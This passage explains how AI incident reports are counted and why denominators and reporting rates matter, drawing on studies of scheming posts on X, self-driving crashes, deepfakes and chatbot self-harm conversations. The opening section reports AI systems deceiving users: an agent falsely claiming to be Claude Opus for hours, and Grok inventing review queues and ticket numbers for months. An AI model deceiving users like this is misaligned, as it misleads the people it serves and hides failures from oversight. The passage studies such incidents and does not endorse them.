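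Scheming is a particular problem at the detection filter, because a user who is successfully deceived has nothing to report. Many of the incidents became public only because the deception broke down. In one, an agent that had failed to start Claude Opus presented itself as Opus for seven hours before acknowledging that it wasn't. In another, the chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist, and the user would not have posted about it without first challenging Grok.

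The researchers found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's stated reasoning differs from the process that produced its answer. They suggest that unfaithful reasoning may be too subtle to notice outside experiments. The lack of clear cases on X is therefore little evidence that it is rare. Similarly, if AI systems became better at deception, reports of it could fall even as it became more common.

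An investigator can't use a single reporting probability to correct for both unreported accidents and unreported deception. The ordinary accidents that do the most visible damage are probably the most likely to reach a public record, but a deception may be less likely to be recorded the more successful it is.

### What a rise in reports could mean

The number of scheming-related incidents on X rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, an increase of 4.9 times. If N is the number of uses of AI, p the failure rate per use and r the chance that a failure produces a report, then, leaving out false reports,

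number of reports = N × p × r.

An increase of 4.9 times in the reports could come from any of the three factors or from a combination:

| Change in use (N) | Change in failure rate (p) | Change in reporting (r) | Change in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×4.9 | ×1 | ×1 | ×4.9 |
| ×1 | ×4.9 | ×1 | ×4.9 |
| ×1 | ×1 | ×4.9 | ×4.9 |
| ×3.5 | ×0.7 | ×2 | ×4.9 |

In the last row, AI systems have become *less* likely to fail each time someone uses them.

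Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for changes in attention by comparing the rise in scheming incidents with two broader counts of posts. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening increased by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI by a factor of 1.3. Scheming incidents rose much faster, so a general increase in complaints about AI is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But people may have become more likely to post convincing screenshots, and neither comparison measures how much people used AI agents.

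Use was certainly growing. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. At a fourfold annual rate, spending would grow about 1.6 times in four months, roughly the time between the first and last months of the X study. If the use of agents grew at the same rate, it would account for a factor of 1.6 in the increase and leave a factor of about three for failure rates and reporting. But spending is a poor measure of use, and several popular agents came out during those months, so the use of agents may have grown much faster. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also list wider adoption and changes in reporting as possible explanations.

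### Missing denominators

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the lack of a count of AI uses is the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. A failure rate is the number of failures (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities to fail (the denominator).

Often nobody has counted how many times an AI system has been used. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but calculating a rate of discrimination would require the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which employers don't have to disclose.

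Even where counting is possible, people may disagree about what to count. For medical AI, Santoro considers counting every output the system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to its advice, or every patient encounter in which it is active. Suppose a hospital links ten injuries to a system that produced 1,000,000 outputs, informed 20,000 decisions and was active in 5,000 encounters. The injury rate is one per 100,000 outputs, one per 2,000 decisions or one per 500 encounters. All three rates are correct, but comparing one hospital's rate per output with another's rate per encounter would be misleading.

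Santoro regards self-driving cars as the one area of AI where this problem has largely been solved, but the comparison by Abraham and colleagues suggests that even there it takes some care. They had mileage only for December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The AI Incident Database had 39 incidents from those years, or 1.67 per million miles. The similarity to the human rate of roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles means very little, because the 39 incidents include some from outside California, where the mileage wasn't counted, and some that police would never have recorded. The database also probably missed many minor collisions.

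When a direct count is unavailable, researchers use a proxy. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular software tools, giving less weight to older bookmarks. This measures interest in the tools more than use of them, since someone can bookmark a tool without ever opening it and a single user can make thousands of deepfakes. They therefore describe their deepfake results as patterns of reporting relative to the availability of tools, rather than as rates of harm.

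Mengesha and colleagues show how much the denominator can change a conclusion. In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, they also estimated how many conversations in the United States involved users seeking support, and in how many of those the chatbot responded harmfully:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | ×6 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
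| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | ×0.56 |

The estimated number of harmful conversations rose much less than the sixfold increase in harm suggested by the database entries, and the risk per conversation fell by almost half. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 described individual people, or about one for every 670,000 harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues note that such conversations are unlikely to enter a database unless physical harm follows.

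The raw counts from the second database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, gave an even more misleading trend, with eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles into events automatically using a four-day window, so it can count later coverage of a lawsuit as a new incident.

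The estimates of harmful conversations are uncertain too. The researchers assumed that 0.15% of weekly users of every major chatbot had relevant conversations, the figure OpenAI published for ChatGPT in October 2025. They also applied the share of harmful responses in OpenAI's own tests to all relevant conversations, although the tests used "challenging" ones. Ordinary conversations may well have gone better. The fall from 60% to 33% comes directly from these tests and is only as reliable as they are. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the others, the researchers estimated a 59% probability that use was rising while the risk per conversation fell.

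Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than absolute numbers because a constant bias cancels out. If a database always captures one failure in 10,000, twice as many entries means twice as many failures. This holds only if r, the share of failures captured, stays the same, and r can change when a story becomes famous, a novelty wears off or a new group of users arrives. Cruise's suspension seems to have changed r within months.

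Even a company that knows exactly how many outputs its system produced needs to know r, the share of failures that users report, to estimate how many outputs failed. To compare two kinds of failure, it needs a separate r for each. If users report 3% of crashes in generated code but only 0.03% of subtle errors in medical advice, equal numbers of complaints would mean that the medical errors were 100 times as common.
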